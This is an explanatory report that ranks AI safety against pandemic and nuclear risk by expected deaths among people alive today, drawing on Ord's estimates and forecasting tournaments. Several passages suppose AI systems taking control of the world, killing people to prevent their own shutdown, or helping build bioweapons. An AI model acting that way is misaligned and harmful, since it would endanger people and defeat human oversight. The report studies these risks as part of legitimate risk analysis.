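# AI safety or pandemic prevention: which ranks higher when only people alive today count

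## The question and the calculation behind it

AI safety, pandemic prevention and nuclear risk reduction address disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. People in AI safety try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from escaping human control or doing mass harm in other ways. Pandemic prevention at this scale mostly concerns germs far deadlier than the virus behind COVID-19, including any that someone might engineer and release. Nuclear risk reduction aims to make a large nuclear war less likely, or less deadly if it comes. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, have argued for years about which field should come first.

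The question is whether AI safety ranks above pandemic prevention and nuclear risk reduction when only people alive today count. AI safety often ranks first, and future generations are a large part of the reason. If every human dies, nobody is born afterwards, and the people who might have been born could outnumber the living many times over. By this reasoning, a modest chance of extinction outweighs a much larger chance of a war or pandemic that kills billions but leaves survivors. Many people reject this reasoning, and governments do not budget by it.

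### Terms

Extinction means that every human dies. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. AI systems taking permanent power over a living but helpless population would be one example. A sub-extinction catastrophe kills very many people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to continue.

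Existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive, so a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance is giving a lower chance that everyone dies. Multiplying that 10% by the world's population overstates the expected deaths, and the error grows with the share of the 10% that belongs to futures with survivors.

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time. The usual alternative in these debates is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets the two views against each other in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, a dialogue between two versions of himself. He starts by asking how many lives preventing extinction would save.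 The answer could be 8 billion (everyone alive now), 80 billion (the next ten generations), or 625 quadrillion (one estimate of everyone who could ever be born). With digital people it could be far more.

Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side holds that making someone more likely to exist does not benefit that person. His utilitarian side has a good reply. Nearly everyone thinks it valuable to prevent a life so wretched that the person would wish never to have lived. But if preventing bad lives is good and preventing good lives is neutral, then creating a life can only be neutral or bad, and extinction starts to look welcome. However, adding up everyone's well-being, born and unborn, commits the utilitarian to preferring a world of 10^18 people in torment, plus enough barely decent lives, over a world of 10^18 happy people. Karnofsky ends up sympathetic to both sides.

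A present-generation count includes only benefits to people alive now. People can use one without settling the dialogue above. A finance ministry might use it because living citizens pay the taxes, and someone undecided about the unborn might use it to find out whether the indecision matters. It is cruder than most person-affecting views, many of which also include people who will be born whatever anyone does today. A comment on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer, which harms people whom no present-generation count would include.

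### The formula

For each field the comparison comes down to one sum:

lives of present people saved per dollar = Σ (p × N) × r

Here p is the probability of an outcome, N is the number of people now alive whom that outcome would kill, and p × N is the expected number of deaths from it. Tractability is measured by r, the share of the risk that one more dollar removes. The sign Σ means adding the results for every outcome (extinction, a pandemic with 5 billion dead, a pandemic with 500 million dead).

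In an example with invented figures, a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would kill 5 billion people, so the expected deaths are 100 million. If spending $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, it saves 1 million lives in expectation, at $1,000 each.

The 1% in that example is easy to misread. Removing 1% of a 2% risk lowers it to 1.98%, a fall of 0.02 percentage points. Someone who takes "cuts the risk by 1%" to mean a full percentage point, from 2% to 1%, will calculate 50 million lives saved at $20 each. Published estimates do not always make clear which meaning applies, and a fiftyfold error could easily be larger than the real differences between the fields.

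The calculation has to treat each outcome separately because spending can affect one without affecting another. For example, a stocked refuge that lets a few thousand people survive a plague turns an extinction into a sub-extinction catastrophe. A longtermist might consider that the best use of money, but it saves only a few thousand lives among people alive today. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley call such measures "pure longtermist goods" and base their main case for government spending on a cost-benefit test that excludes them.

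| Quantity | Section that supplies it |
|---|---|
| Probability of each outcome, and deaths if it happens | Expected deaths from AI, pandemics and nuclear war |
| How many of today's people are still alive when it happens, and how many years they lose | When the catastrophe comes and who is still alive |
| Share of the risk that more money removes | What a further dollar buys in each field |
| Money value of the lives saved | The government cost-benefit test; How much of national income each risk would justify |
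| Gains to living people that the formula leaves out | What people alive today stand to gain from advanced AI |

### What leaving out future people does

Extinction would kill all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today. A very large catastrophe short of extinction might kill 5 billion, which is Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a "global catastrophe". If only present people count, extinction is about 1.6 times as bad (8.2 / 5), so a 1.6% chance of the smaller catastrophe is about as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

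If we also count 100 billion future people who will live only if humanity survives, extinction means the loss of 108.2 billion lives. The 100 billion is illustrative and low, since on Karnofsky's numbers it covers roughly the next dozen generations. The smaller catastrophe still means the loss of 5 billion lives if the survivors' descendants refill the world quickly, so the ratio between the two losses rises to about 22. With 625 quadrillion future people, the ratio would be about 125 million, and hardly anything except extinction could affect the ranking.

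In 1984, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. For the people alive at the time, the second is nearly as bad as the third. But Parfit argued that if every generation counts equally, going from 99% to 100% is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 99%.

That argument depends on the population recovering after the 99% catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, checked whether economists' models of how people decide to have children predict such a recovery. The model that goes back to Thomas Malthus does. In it, natural resources limit the population, so after a mass death each survivor has more land and income and can afford more children, and the population grows back to its old limit.

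Two other models give different results. If social norms fix family size, a population that halves stays indefinitely at half of what it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, parents value both their own consumption and having children. Scarce labour raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes time away from work more expensive. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden found that populations partly recover from losses below about 13%, while larger losses become proportionally larger over time. They caution that this calibration shows only that such outcomes are possible.

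Their more robust result needs no calibration. If a nuclear war killed half the people and destroyed half of the factories, houses and machines, each survivor would have as much capital to work with as before. Wages would not change, so in models where wages and wealth drive fertility, family size would not change either, and the population would stay at half of what it would have been without the war.

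A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 8.2 billion people removes 61% of the population. If the population then stays 61% smaller forever, the catastrophe also removes 61 billion of the 100 billion future lives.

| Who counts | Lives lost in extinction | Lives lost when 5 billion die | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8.2 billion | 5 billion | 1.6 |
| Plus 100 billion future people, full recovery | 108.2 billion | 5 billion | 22 |
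| Plus 100 billion future people, no recovery | 108.2 billion | 66 billion | 1.6 |

The last row matches the first regardless of the 100 billion figure, because a permanent, proportional gap scales with the size of the future. Alexandrie and Eden express this as a "long-term value ratio", which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, the ratio is 1 by definition. For the smaller catastrophe in the table, it is about 0.08 with full recovery and 1 with none.

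In the no-recovery row, it is hard to believe that family norms would maintain a 61% gap for the dozen generations in the example, let alone for thousands, since they have changed enormously within two centuries. But the Malthusian model fits modern life badly. Incomes have risen since the Industrial Revolution while fertility has fallen, and many countries are now below replacement. Alexandrie and Eden allow that resource limits could constrain population again, for instance if AI-driven growth ran into shortages of land or energy. The truth is probably somewhere between the two rows, so the longtermist's extra weight on extinction is real but much less certain than the 22 suggests. Counting only the present generation gives 1.6 whether or not the population recovers.

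### What "ranking" means

People who say that AI safety ranks above pandemic prevention can mean different things. They may mean that the problem is bigger, measured in expected deaths. They may mean that the next dollar does more good if spent on AI safety, which also depends on how tractable the problem is and how much others have already spent on it. Or they may only mean that an AI safety programme passes a test, such as benefits exceeding costs.

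The risk that carries more expected deaths is not always the one where additional money saves more lives. Suppose one risk carries 300 million expected deaths and another 30 million, and a further $1 billion would remove 0.1% of the larger risk or 2% of the smaller. The money would save 300,000 lives if spent on the larger risk and 600,000 if spent on the smaller. Both programmes would pass the usual American cost-benefit test by a factor of thousands, so passing it doesn't show which should rank higher. They would cost about $3,300 and $1,700 per life saved, while the value of a statistical life, the sum people would together pay for small cuts in risk that save one life on average, is around $10 million in the United States, the figure William MacAskill used in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025).

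The framework in Alexandrie and Eden's paper has a consequence here that deserves more attention than it gets. They suppose that policymakers care only about present lives and spread a fixed budget over many risks as well as possible. Write C(m) for the probability of a disaster when spending on it is m, and U for the share of present people who survive the disaster. Good policymakers move money around until

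C′(m) × (U − 1)

has the same value for every risk. In words, the last dollar saves the same number of present lives wherever it goes, because if it saved more in one field, money would flow there until the advantage vanished. Under those assumptions the present-generation ranking of the next dollar is a tie, however unequal the risks are in size. Real governments do nothing of the kind, of course. But it follows that a present-generation case for putting AI safety first has to rest on some misallocation, on governments and donors having spent too little there relative to what money can achieve, and the sheer size of the danger is not enough.

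### How the argument developed

The idea that ordinary prudence justifies spending to prevent the end of the world is older than the current interest in AI. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* that society gives such threats far too little attention. According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, his rough formula for the right investment in prevention was the cost of the disaster times its probability. This is p × N expressed in money, without r. Spending the whole expected loss makes sense only if the money removes the whole risk, so the formula gives a generous upper limit for a budget.

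Asteroids were the standard example then. Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level impacts, and explained that the expected value was high because it "represents the value of all future human lives". Three years after Posner, future people were again central to the case. Asteroids suited both writers because astronomers can count them and engineers can estimate the cost of deflecting one. The risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war can't be estimated this way, and most of the later disagreements come from that.

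Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the present-generation version to a wide audience in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. He mainly argued that prevention passes an ordinary government cost-benefit test even when only the lives of current citizens count. He also put the chance of an impact on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a million per century. The field started with that risk but now focuses on very different ones.

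In 2022 the argument moved to what advocates should tell newcomers. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he was sceptical of total utilitarianism and had some sympathy for person-affecting views, but thought neither made much practical difference. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Nanda (2022) claimed that most of effective altruism's priorities can be justified by believing that there is at least a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within his lifetime and at least a 0.1% chance of a biological disaster doing so.

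Those numbers are thresholds for the size of each risk and don't include the cost of reducing it. They put AI ahead, with 82 million expected deaths against 8.2 million. But Nanda writes that there is a much stronger case for something that kills almost everyone than for something that kills literally everyone, and that he personally doesn't care much about the difference. Counting such risks can erase AI's lead when only people alive today count. If there is also a 1.5% chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people, it adds 75 million expected deaths, and biology draws level with AI. If the 100 billion future people count too, and humanity fully recovers from that pandemic, the same estimates put AI ahead by a factor of about six.

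Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, made a similar case two months later in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He pointed out that unaligned AI might kill the reader and everyone the reader knows, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on the far future. He also looked for cases where counting future people changes the answer. In one, the choice is between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a war that kills all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to preventing 100 million deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should be indifferent, while a longtermist would prefer to prevent the war. Alexander dismissed this case as contrived because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

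Alexander's more realistic comparison, which is about money, starts from the claim that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. He believed that $30 million could "probably do much better" than a one-in-a-million cut in the risk. The comparison depends on that belief, for which he offers no evidence. If returns stay constant, it implies that $3 billion would cut the risk by well over 0.01 percentage points, which is plausible but has never been measured. Others on the forum replied with rough calculations in which AI, pandemic and nuclear work came out within a factor of about three of one another. Those estimates are too rough for such a small gap to establish a ranking. Alexander's comparison could not establish one either, because he compared existential risk work as a whole with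 global health and did not separate AI from pandemics or war.

MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* argues for longtermism, replied under Alexander's post that people who count the future and people who don't may agree for now, but called this "a very fragile state of affairs". More money could use up the cheap opportunities that both sides like, or the evidence could change. He also raised a possibility that Alexander and Nanda had not discussed. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who comes to see how much advanced AI could do for them, might decide that the gains far outweigh the risk of disaster and want the technology sooner.

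## Expected deaths from AI, pandemics and nuclear war

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice* and discussed them in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. The AI figure is the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2120, and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do.

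On these numbers AI outweighs nuclear war by 100 to 1. But Ord's estimate for nuclear war is low largely because he expects humanity to recover from most such wars. Shulman and Thornley report in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, and they assume that it would kill at least 5 billion people. That makes 250 million expected deaths, compared with 820 million from AI if every AI existential catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people, an assumption examined below.

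| Danger | Ord's existential risk | Outcome counted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% chance that 8.2 billion die | 820 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 3% chance that 8.2 billion die | 246 million |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 5% chance that 5 billion die | 250 million |

So the ratio between AI and nuclear war falls from 100:1 in existential risk to about 3:1 in expected deaths. For engineered pandemics and nuclear war, it falls from 30:1 to 1:1.

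The pandemic figure is probably too low on Ord's own view, because it leaves out engineered pandemics that kill billions of people without ending civilisation. A 2008 survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes implies a similar total. The median respondent put the chance of an engineered pandemic causing extinction before 2100 at 2%, and the chance of one killing at least 1 billion people at 10%. If the 10% includes the 2%, that comes to at least 244 million expected deaths (2% of 8.2 billion plus 8% of 1 billion).

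*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* highlights Ord's caveat that readers should trust his numbers only to the right order of magnitude. Errors of that size could easily erase or reverse a gap of 3 to 1, though a gap of 100 to 1 could survive them. His estimates also assume a good deal of future work on safety. He puts the total existential risk for the century at 1 in 6, but would put it at 1 in 3 if people went on mostly ignoring the dangers.

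### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Ord's numbers are one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had predicted unusually well in earlier contests, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

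The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and closer predictions earned better scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons. From June to October 2022 the participants made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

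The tournament defined a catastrophe as one cause killing more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today would be more than 820 million deaths. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Participants answered questions about the worst pathogens separately, in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, because the organisers worried that written arguments about how to kill most of humanity with a germ might help someone do it.

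The AI medians below come from Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, the pathogen medians from Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear medians from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. All are chances by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction |
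|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% |

The table uses a different panel of experts for each subject, with about 30 people on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and only 7 on pathogens. The superforecasters are mostly the same people throughout, so their column is better for comparing causes.

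If only extinction mattered, both groups would rank AI first, at a little over five times the risk from nuclear weapons. But the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

### When nuclear war overtakes AI

To turn these chances into deaths, someone has to decide how many people a catastrophe kills when it stops short of extinction. Participants forecast only whether the toll would pass 10%. Call the average toll of a sub-extinction catastrophe T. For the superforecasters' view of AI, the calculation is

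expected deaths = 0.38% × 8.2 billion + (2.13% − 0.38%) × T

The subtraction avoids counting extinctions twice, since the catastrophes include them. Expected deaths are 31 million plus 1.75% of T, the average toll, for AI and 6 million plus 3.93% of T for nuclear weapons. The AI total is higher unless T exceeds about 1.15 billion.

By definition, T, the average death toll of a sub-extinction catastrophe, is at least 820 million. On the superforecasters' figures, AI causes the most expected deaths only if T is below 1.15 billion. Above that, nuclear war causes more. The table gives the results in millions of deaths by 2100.

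| Average toll of a sub-extinction catastrophe | 0.82 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI | 46 | 49 | 66 | 119 |
| Superforecasters: nuclear weapons | 38 | 45 | 85 | 202 |
| Superforecasters: all pathogens | 16 | 19 | 37 | 90 |
| Experts: AI | 320 | 336 | 426 | 696 |
| Experts: nuclear weapons | 106 | 120 | 194 | 418 |
| Experts: all pathogens | 106 | 111 | 140 | 225 |

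The experts give AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. Both are higher than the figures for nuclear weapons, so AI has more expected deaths whatever the average toll. The ratio falls from 3 to 1 at the lowest toll to 1.7 to 1 at 5 billion.

However, the average death toll may differ by cause. If nuclear catastrophes killed 2 billion people on average, AI catastrophes would have to kill about 3 billion on average to cause as many expected deaths under the superforecasters' figures. Under the experts' figures, nuclear catastrophes would have to kill 3.7 billion on average to match the expected deaths from AI, even if AI catastrophes killed only the minimum of 820 million.

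Medians also give only a rough estimate of expected deaths. Subtracting one group median from another does not give the median of the differences, and expected deaths should be calculated from the average of people's beliefs. The size of the most extreme answers doesn't affect a median, so a forecaster who puts AI extinction at 40% moves it no more than one who says 5%. The participants disagreed more about AI than about nuclear weapons, so using averages would probably raise AI's total most.

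### A takeover that leaves people alive

The tournament counted only deaths, so an AI system that took control of the world without killing anyone would have met neither threshold. Ord's 10% estimate includes such takeovers.

The estimate of 820 million expected deaths from AI therefore depends on what share of takeovers kill everyone. If 30% do and the rest kill nobody, AI accounts for about 250 million expected deaths, the same as for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Below 30%, AI ranks third on Ord's numbers.

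Some tournament participants argued that an AI system would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill the millions of people who live in remote places, and that it might prefer to seek resources in space. Others thought that AI systems might kill people to prevent a shutdown, make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal, or fight one another with humans as collateral damage. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes end in extinction, and the experts' imply 25%. For nuclear catastrophes, the shares are 2% and 7%. The AI shares leave out bloodless takeovers, so the share of all takeovers that kill everyone could be lower.

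In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander reasoned that the forecasters' low extinction figures must mean they expect some AI catastrophes to kill many people but not everyone. Humans might fight a war against AI and win, an AI without much agency might help terrorists build a bioweapon, or AI might defeat humanity but let people go on living in some form.

In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Because the question combines the two outcomes, the 5% figure is not an estimate of extinction alone.

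A count of deaths treats an AI takeover that kills no one as harmless. That is surely wrong even for someone who cares only about people alive today, since they would be the ones living under it. Suppose such a person thinks that permanent subjection is half as bad as death, and that 30% of takeovers kill everyone while the other 70% kill no one. Ord's 10% risk is then as bad as 533 million expected deaths, and AI again ranks first, by two to one. The ranking for people alive today can therefore depend on a value judgement about life under AI control as well as on forecasts.

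### Nuclear winter

The 5 billion deaths in the calculation for nuclear war come mostly from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years. Several groups of climate modellers have found that the resulting drop in temperature and rainfall could kill most crops. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined such results with estimates of how many warheads each side would use, and calculated that a war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman expects fewer warheads to be used, a lower risk of severe cooling and more success with emergency food measures, but he and Thornley still put the expected toll in the billions.

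Other scientists, including Reisner and colleagues (2018) and Seitz (2011), both cited by Shulman and Thornley, doubt that the cooling would be so severe. The tournament's participants also disagreed. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Some questioned how well soot from volcanic eruptions can stand in for soot from burning cities, and pointed out that the results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in which season. One team noted that much of the research comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, but it could not tell whether the campaigning had shaped the models or the models had led to the campaigning.

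The dispute over the death toll changes the result by about a factor of ten. With Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war, a toll of 5.5 billion gives 275 million expected deaths. A war that killed 500 million people directly (an invented figure for comparison) and left harvests mostly intact would give 25 million. Nuclear war would then rank far behind AI and engineered pandemics on Ord's numbers, and better forecasts of whether a war will happen would not close the gap.

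It is harder to tell how much doubts about nuclear winter have already lowered the superforecasters' 4%. Many participants thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a great many warheads aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, so a forecaster who rejects the winter models will give a lower chance of catastrophe even if they think a large war quite likely. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction, which the institute took as a sign that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about nuclear war.

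### What the forecasters had to go on

To estimate the risk of natural pandemics, the tournament's teams looked at how often in history a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. They mostly settled on a yearly chance of 0.3% to 0.35%, though estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% depending on which centuries they included and how far they trusted old death counts. The central estimate implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The forecasters then lowered it, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. The superforecasters ended at 3.63% and the experts at 8.14%.

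Nuclear weapons have never killed anywhere near a tenth of humanity, even at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so most forecasters started from a base rate of zero for nuclear catastrophe. Some used a rule of thumb that if an event has not happened in n years, the upper limit on its yearly chance is 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 77 years, that limit is 3.9% a year, or about 95% by 2100, so the historical record does little to narrow the estimate.

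Near-misses are the other source of evidence about the risk of nuclear war. The Cuban Missile Crisis is the most famous, and governments have since declassified accounts of many accidents and false alarms. A forecaster can count such incidents and guess how likely each was to end in war, but the resulting estimate depends mostly on that guess. Martin Hellman estimated that crises like Cuba create a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of war between the United States and Russia, or 2% to 39% over a century. Some of the worst incidents may also still be secret.

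The forecasters had no AI catastrophes or near-misses to count, so they had to argue from how the technology might develop. The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about risks with less of a historical record. Their median forecasts for catastrophe were almost equal for natural pathogens, but the experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons, nearly four times for engineered pathogens and almost six times for AI.

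Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of that last gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, which still left a sixfold gap between the groups.

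### Criticisms of the tournament

The forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander pointed out in 2023 that some of them were already out of date. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive AI model by 2024 would cost $35 million to train, but a leak suggested that OpenAI had spent $63 million on GPT-4. A strict Turing test requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. The superforecasters expected an AI system to pass one in 2060 and the experts expected it in 2045, but Alexander thought GPT-4 was already close.

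Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, said he had met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had disappointed before. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

There are also reasons to distrust the experts' higher figures. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The answer format may also distort estimates of small chances. When the organisers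 surveyed the public, respondents who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested that.

Whether AI or nuclear war comes first depends on whether the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts are used, and the two groups' track records so far don't help with that choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found no overall difference in accuracy.

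Reciprocal scoring gives some support to the lower estimates, since the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. The best fifth of the AI experts put AI catastrophe at 3% and AI extinction at 0.24%, which comes to 47 million expected deaths at an average toll of 1 billion, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. But that group contained only five people, and no one yet knows whether people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events decades away.

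### Newer forecasts

Alexander tried to update the AI figure using Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Between the summer of 2022 and mid-2023, the site's estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. He calculated that if the superforecasters had moved in proportion, their estimate would have risen by about three percentage points, to about 5%. If their estimate for extinction also rose in proportion, to 0.9%, AI would overtake nuclear weapons at every average toll. But when the institute asked a few of the superforecasters again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

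The nuclear figure has changed too. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

The second of these estimates is hard to reconcile with the tournament. In 2022 its superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 that would kill some 80 times as many people. An event that kills 820 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller threshold should have the higher probability, and the tournament's five extra years can hardly account for the difference. Russia had invaded Ukraine a few months before the tournament, which may have raised its estimates, or the 2024 panel may have held different views.

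If the 2024 superforecasters are right and the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of a war with at least 10 million dead by 2100 is about 3.6%. That is below the tournament's 4% for a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which should be less likely. If half of the wars with at least 10 million dead killed more than a tenth of humanity, the 4% would fall to 1.8%, and AI would again lead at every average death toll. The experts' figures are consistent, since 5% by 2045 extends to about 17% by 2100, well above their 8% for the deadlier wars.

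Other forecasts support the opposite conclusion. In 2025 Metaculus users put the chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 at 11%, though their definition includes exchanges that would kill far fewer than 820 million people. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that nuclear risk had risen since his book because of the war in Ukraine and a possible new arms race. He saw changes in both directions for pandemic risk, since COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also spurred vaccine development.

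The largest revision concerns engineered pathogens. Shulman and Thornley combined two Metaculus forecasts from 2025: a 33% chance that the population falls by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen is the cause if it does. The product is 7.6%, more than nine times the superforecasters' 0.8% and well above the experts' 3%. It implies at least 62 million expected deaths, since each such pandemic would kill at least 10% of the population. However, Metaculus users have been gloomier than the tournament's participants about everything, so their pandemic figure should be compared with their own 2023 figure for AI, not the superforecasters'. Their AI figure was 15%, about twice as high.

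### Pandemics like COVID-19

The estimates so far leave out pandemics on the scale people have lived through. COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million people (estimates of excess deaths run from about 15 to 30 million), which is about a quarter of 1% of humanity and far below the tournament's threshold. Such pandemics can still contribute a large part of the expected deaths because they are so much more frequent than those above the threshold.

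Since 1918, two fast-moving pandemics have each killed more than 10 million people: the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. That is a rate of nearly 2% a year. If each had killed only as many people as COVID-19 did, the expected toll would be about 400,000 deaths a year, or 30 million by 2100. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only two events, and starting the count in a pandemic year raises it slightly.

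The middle group is pandemics that kill more than 1% but less than 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 5.8% chance of one by 2100, with natural and engineered pathogens combined, and the experts' answers imply about 14.5%. If such a pandemic kills 200 million people, slightly fewer than the 1918 influenza would kill today at the same death rate, it adds 12 million expected deaths by the superforecasters' estimate and 29 million by the experts'. The table adds up expected deaths from all three sizes of pandemic, in millions by 2100, assuming the largest kill 1 billion people on average.

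| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics that kill more than 10% of humanity | 19 | 111 |
| Pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% | 12 | 29 |
| Pandemics about the size of COVID-19 | 30 | 30 |
| All pandemics | 61 | 170 |
| AI, for comparison | 49 | 336 |
| Nuclear weapons, for comparison | 45 | 120 |

On the superforecasters' figures, including smaller pandemics more than triples the expected deaths from pandemics and moves them from last place to first. On the experts' figures, it moves pandemics from roughly level with nuclear weapons to a clear second, with half as many expected deaths as AI. The superforecasters' ranking would change if pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 came once a century instead of twice, because their total for pandemics would fall to about 46 million, just behind AI.

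The forecasters thought modern medicine had made the worst natural pandemics several times rarer than history suggests, so the historical rate could be too high for the future. But it is difficult to apply the same discount to pandemics the size of COVID-19, which happened despite modern medicine, with effective vaccines available within a year.

A fair comparison would also include smaller disasters from AI and nuclear war. Smaller nuclear wars would add little. Even if every war in the 2024 superforecasters' 3.6% estimate killed 100 million people, expected deaths would be under 4 million. Smaller AI disasters have no record to extrapolate from. Some of the people a pandemic would kill in 2090 have not been born yet, so counting only people alive today would reduce all these totals, though not equally.

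### Pandemics that AI helps to cause

The comparison has treated AI and pandemics as separate causes, but the tournament's participants listed bioweapons among the ways AI could kill a large part of humanity. Williams also wondered whether some biorisk experts had included the deliberate release of a pathogen by an AI system in their overall figures, since the specific routes they forecast did not seem to add up to their totals. If both panels counted the same disaster, the two rows overlap. The experts' catastrophe medians for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens add up to almost 24%, more than the 20% that the median expert gave for all causes together. Overlap would produce this excess, but so could the fact that different people answered the questions.

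The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached certain capabilities. The participants did not expect those capabilities before 2030, but later tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that models already had some of them.

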